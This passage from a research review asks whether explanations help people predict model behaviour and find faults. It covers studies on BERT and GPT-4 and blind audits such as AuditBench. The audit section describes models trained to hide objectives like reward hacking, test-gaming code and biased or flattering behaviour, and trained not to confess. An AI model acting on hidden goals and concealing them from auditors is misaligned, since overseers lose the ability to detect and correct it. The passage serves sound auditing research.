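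Two groups saw local explanations from LIME or integrated gradients. Two others saw highlights based on the weights of a linear model, which the researchers trained to imitate BERT's labels on about 13,700 additional reviews. The linear model agreed with BERT 88% of the time. One of the two linear-model groups also saw a global explanation, a list of the 20 words with the strongest weights for each label. The table shows each group's difference from a control group that saw no explanations, in percentage points with 95% confidence intervals.

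| Explanation during training | Correct guesses | Drop in BERT's confidence, test reviews | Labels flipped, test reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.0 | −2.9 (−8.6 to 2.8) | −4.4 (−12.5 to 3.7) |
| Integrated gradients | −1.2 | +1.0 (−4.6 to 6.6) | +1.2 (−6.7 to 9.1) |
| Linear imitator's weights | +3.4 | +5.0 (−0.7 to 10.7) | +7.3 (−0.8 to 15.4) |
| Linear imitator's weights and word list | −1.7 | +14.3 (8.7 to 19.9) | +18.7 (10.8 to 26.6) |

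No explanation significantly improved people's guesses. This null result is more informative than the earlier one because the intervals exclude gains of more than 9 points for every group and more than 5.4 points for LIME. Integrated gradients helped people lower BERT's confidence while the highlights were visible, but the benefit disappeared on the test reviews.

The word list had a large effect on editing reviews but none on guessing labels. To predict a label, people have to weigh all the evidence in a review, but to lower the model's confidence they need only a few words that have that effect. The experiment doesn't show that global explanations are generally better than local ones. The advantage may come from having a short list to remember, since Arora and colleagues didn't give any group a list of the words that LIME scored highest across many reviews.

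### Written explanations from newer models

Recent studies mostly test explanations that models write themselves, and many use language models instead of people to make the predictions. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, however, Hong and Roth (2026) recruited 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. The volunteers saw a question and GPT-4's answer, then predicted its answer to a related question, first without GPT-4's explanation and then with it.

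Participants' accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. The explanations may have made people more confident without making them much more accurate, although seeing the same question twice could also have raised their confidence. Hong and Roth call the accuracy gain modest and acknowledge that the study had little power to detect small effects. With 700 predictions in each condition, chance alone could produce a difference of about 5 points. Reliably detecting a 2-point gain would take roughly 9,000 predictions per condition, if the predictions were independent.

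Language models gained far more from the explanations than people did. A stronger model gained about 15 points on average, and a weaker one gained about 30. Part of this gain may come from guessing more often, since the models could decline to guess. On the questions that people also answered, the language model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time. Hong and Roth's results therefore give little reason to estimate a person's gain from a language model's.

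With that caution, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, provide the broadest evidence. They tested explanations from 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, such as two patients who differ in one or two respects. Five language models, some of them also among the 18, predicted the answer to the second case. Explanations raised their accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 points, depending on the model explained. To account for how much room there was to improve, Mayne and colleagues also calculated

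$$\text{normalised gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

For example, an increase from 75% to 82.5% is a normalised gain of 0.075 / 0.25 = 30%. The models' normalised gains ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than those another model wrote for the same answer, so they probably contain some information specific to the model.

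However, for 5% to 15% of explanations, all five predictors were wrong. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would avoid taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and women, the model chose to swerve.

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compared written reasoning with attributions from MExGen, the method for long documents. GPT-5-mini predicted how three smaller models would answer a second question about the same passage. Naming the highest-scoring token changed GPT-5-mini's accuracy by −1.1 to +0.6 points. Quoting the highest-scoring sentence added 10 to 17 points, and step-by-step reasoning added 18 to 24.

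Much of the gain from reasoning came from information about the passage. Llama's reasoning added 24 points when GPT-5-mini predicted Llama's own answers, and 18 on average when GPT-5-mini predicted the other models' answers. The reasoning can also leak the answer. In one example, it noted that the passage had no information about an "Office of Eastern Medicine", and the second question asked when that office was founded.

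### Finding a cue that nobody suspects

In all these studies, the researchers chose what people had to predict. Finding an unknown shortcut is harder, because someone has to look at inputs that trigger it first. If 2% of reviews contain a written rating, a developer who inspects heatmaps for 20 random reviews has a 67% chance of seeing no rating, however faithful the heatmaps are.

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this problem with image models, not language models. They trained classifiers of X-rays and dog photographs to rely on an added text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They then asked 200 people to rate, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The researchers warned only some participants about possible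 false cues. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Averaged gradients | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who saw concept scores clearly rejected the faulty model, and only when they were given a warning. But even without a warning, people who saw gradients or concept scores rated the faulty model a point lower than the sound one, while people who saw no explanation rated the two the same. The explanations may have made people doubtful without showing them what was wrong.

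Automatic comparisons also showed that gradient-based heatmaps often highlighted the tag even in models that ignored it. The heatmaps mostly missed the blurred background, which has no distinct object to highlight. Concept scores gave fewer such false alarms, but they can test only concepts that someone thinks to define. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion, arguing that some explanation methods may detect unknown cues. It proposes a way to compare methods on this task, but a measurable difference between explanations is useful only if people notice and understand it.

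### Blind audits of language models

In a blind audit, researchers train a fault into a model and ask investigators to find it without telling them what it is. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 audit by Marks and colleagues in which three of four human teams found a language model's hidden objective of exploiting flaws in its reward system. That success rate alone doesn't show which tools helped the teams succeed, and four teams are too few to compare tools reliably.

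Sheshadri and colleagues compared sets of auditing tools using an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the investigator. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B with adapters to create 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Some models learned the behaviour from conversations that demonstrated it, and others from documents that described it. The researchers then trained all the models not to confess. The agent audited each model 16 times with each set of tools, and an audit counted as a success if any of the agent's ten final guesses was correct.

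The agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits with plain questioning alone. It did best when a second language model wrote many varied prompts for it. Success rose to 58.0% when the audited model continued these prompts as ordinary documents, outside the chat format, and to 53.2% when it wrote the user's next message. Neither technique made a measurable difference without the second model's help.

Tools that read or changed the model's internal states had mixed results. On models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, these tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger training, they did slightly worse than plain questioning. The agent found one model's bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 audits with a sparse autoencoder, 15 with document prompts, and 1 with questioning alone. For another model, the autoencoder revealed features related to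 competitive programming, but the agent never worked out that the model was writing code to pass specific tests without solving the problem.

Sheshadri and colleagues did not test searches of the training data, so their experiment doesn't measure how much such searches would add. Some prompting tools recovered traces of that data indirectly. For example, one model had learned to give only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. When prompted to write users' messages, the model invented users from Anthropic, and the agent then tested how the model treated such users.

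The 896 audits per tool were enough to establish the large gains from prompting, but they cover only 14 behaviours, so small differences between tools may not hold for other behaviours. The audits also used only one AI investigator, and a person or a stronger agent might use the internal tools better. In the earlier experiment, the agent that read activation differences did much better than one that only asked questions, but its task was to identify the subject of narrow fine-tuning, and it had the original model for comparison.

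### From finding a fault to repairing it

An investigator can confirm a suspected fault with one well-chosen test, such as changing the rating. To discover a fault, the investigator must first come to suspect it, and the audits show that a tool may reveal relevant evidence without leading the investigator to that suspicion. Repairing a fault requires changing the model and showing that the fault is gone.

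None of these experiments tested whether explanations help people correct a model. Arora and colleagues' participants learned to change BERT's output by editing reviews, but they didn't change BERT itself. Adebayo and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Rieger and colleagues, who helped models avoid false cues by penalising unwanted attributions during training. This approach requires someone to identify the cue first.

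A penalty on attributions could also lower the attribution score for "3" without making the classifier rely on it less, much as developers can train a model to produce misleading attention weights. To test the repair, the developers would need to change "3" to "8" in new reviews whose remaining text is clearly negative and check that the label no longer flips. They would also need to check accuracy on reviews without ratings and try other forms of the cue, such as "three stars", in case the repair worked only for the form they tested.
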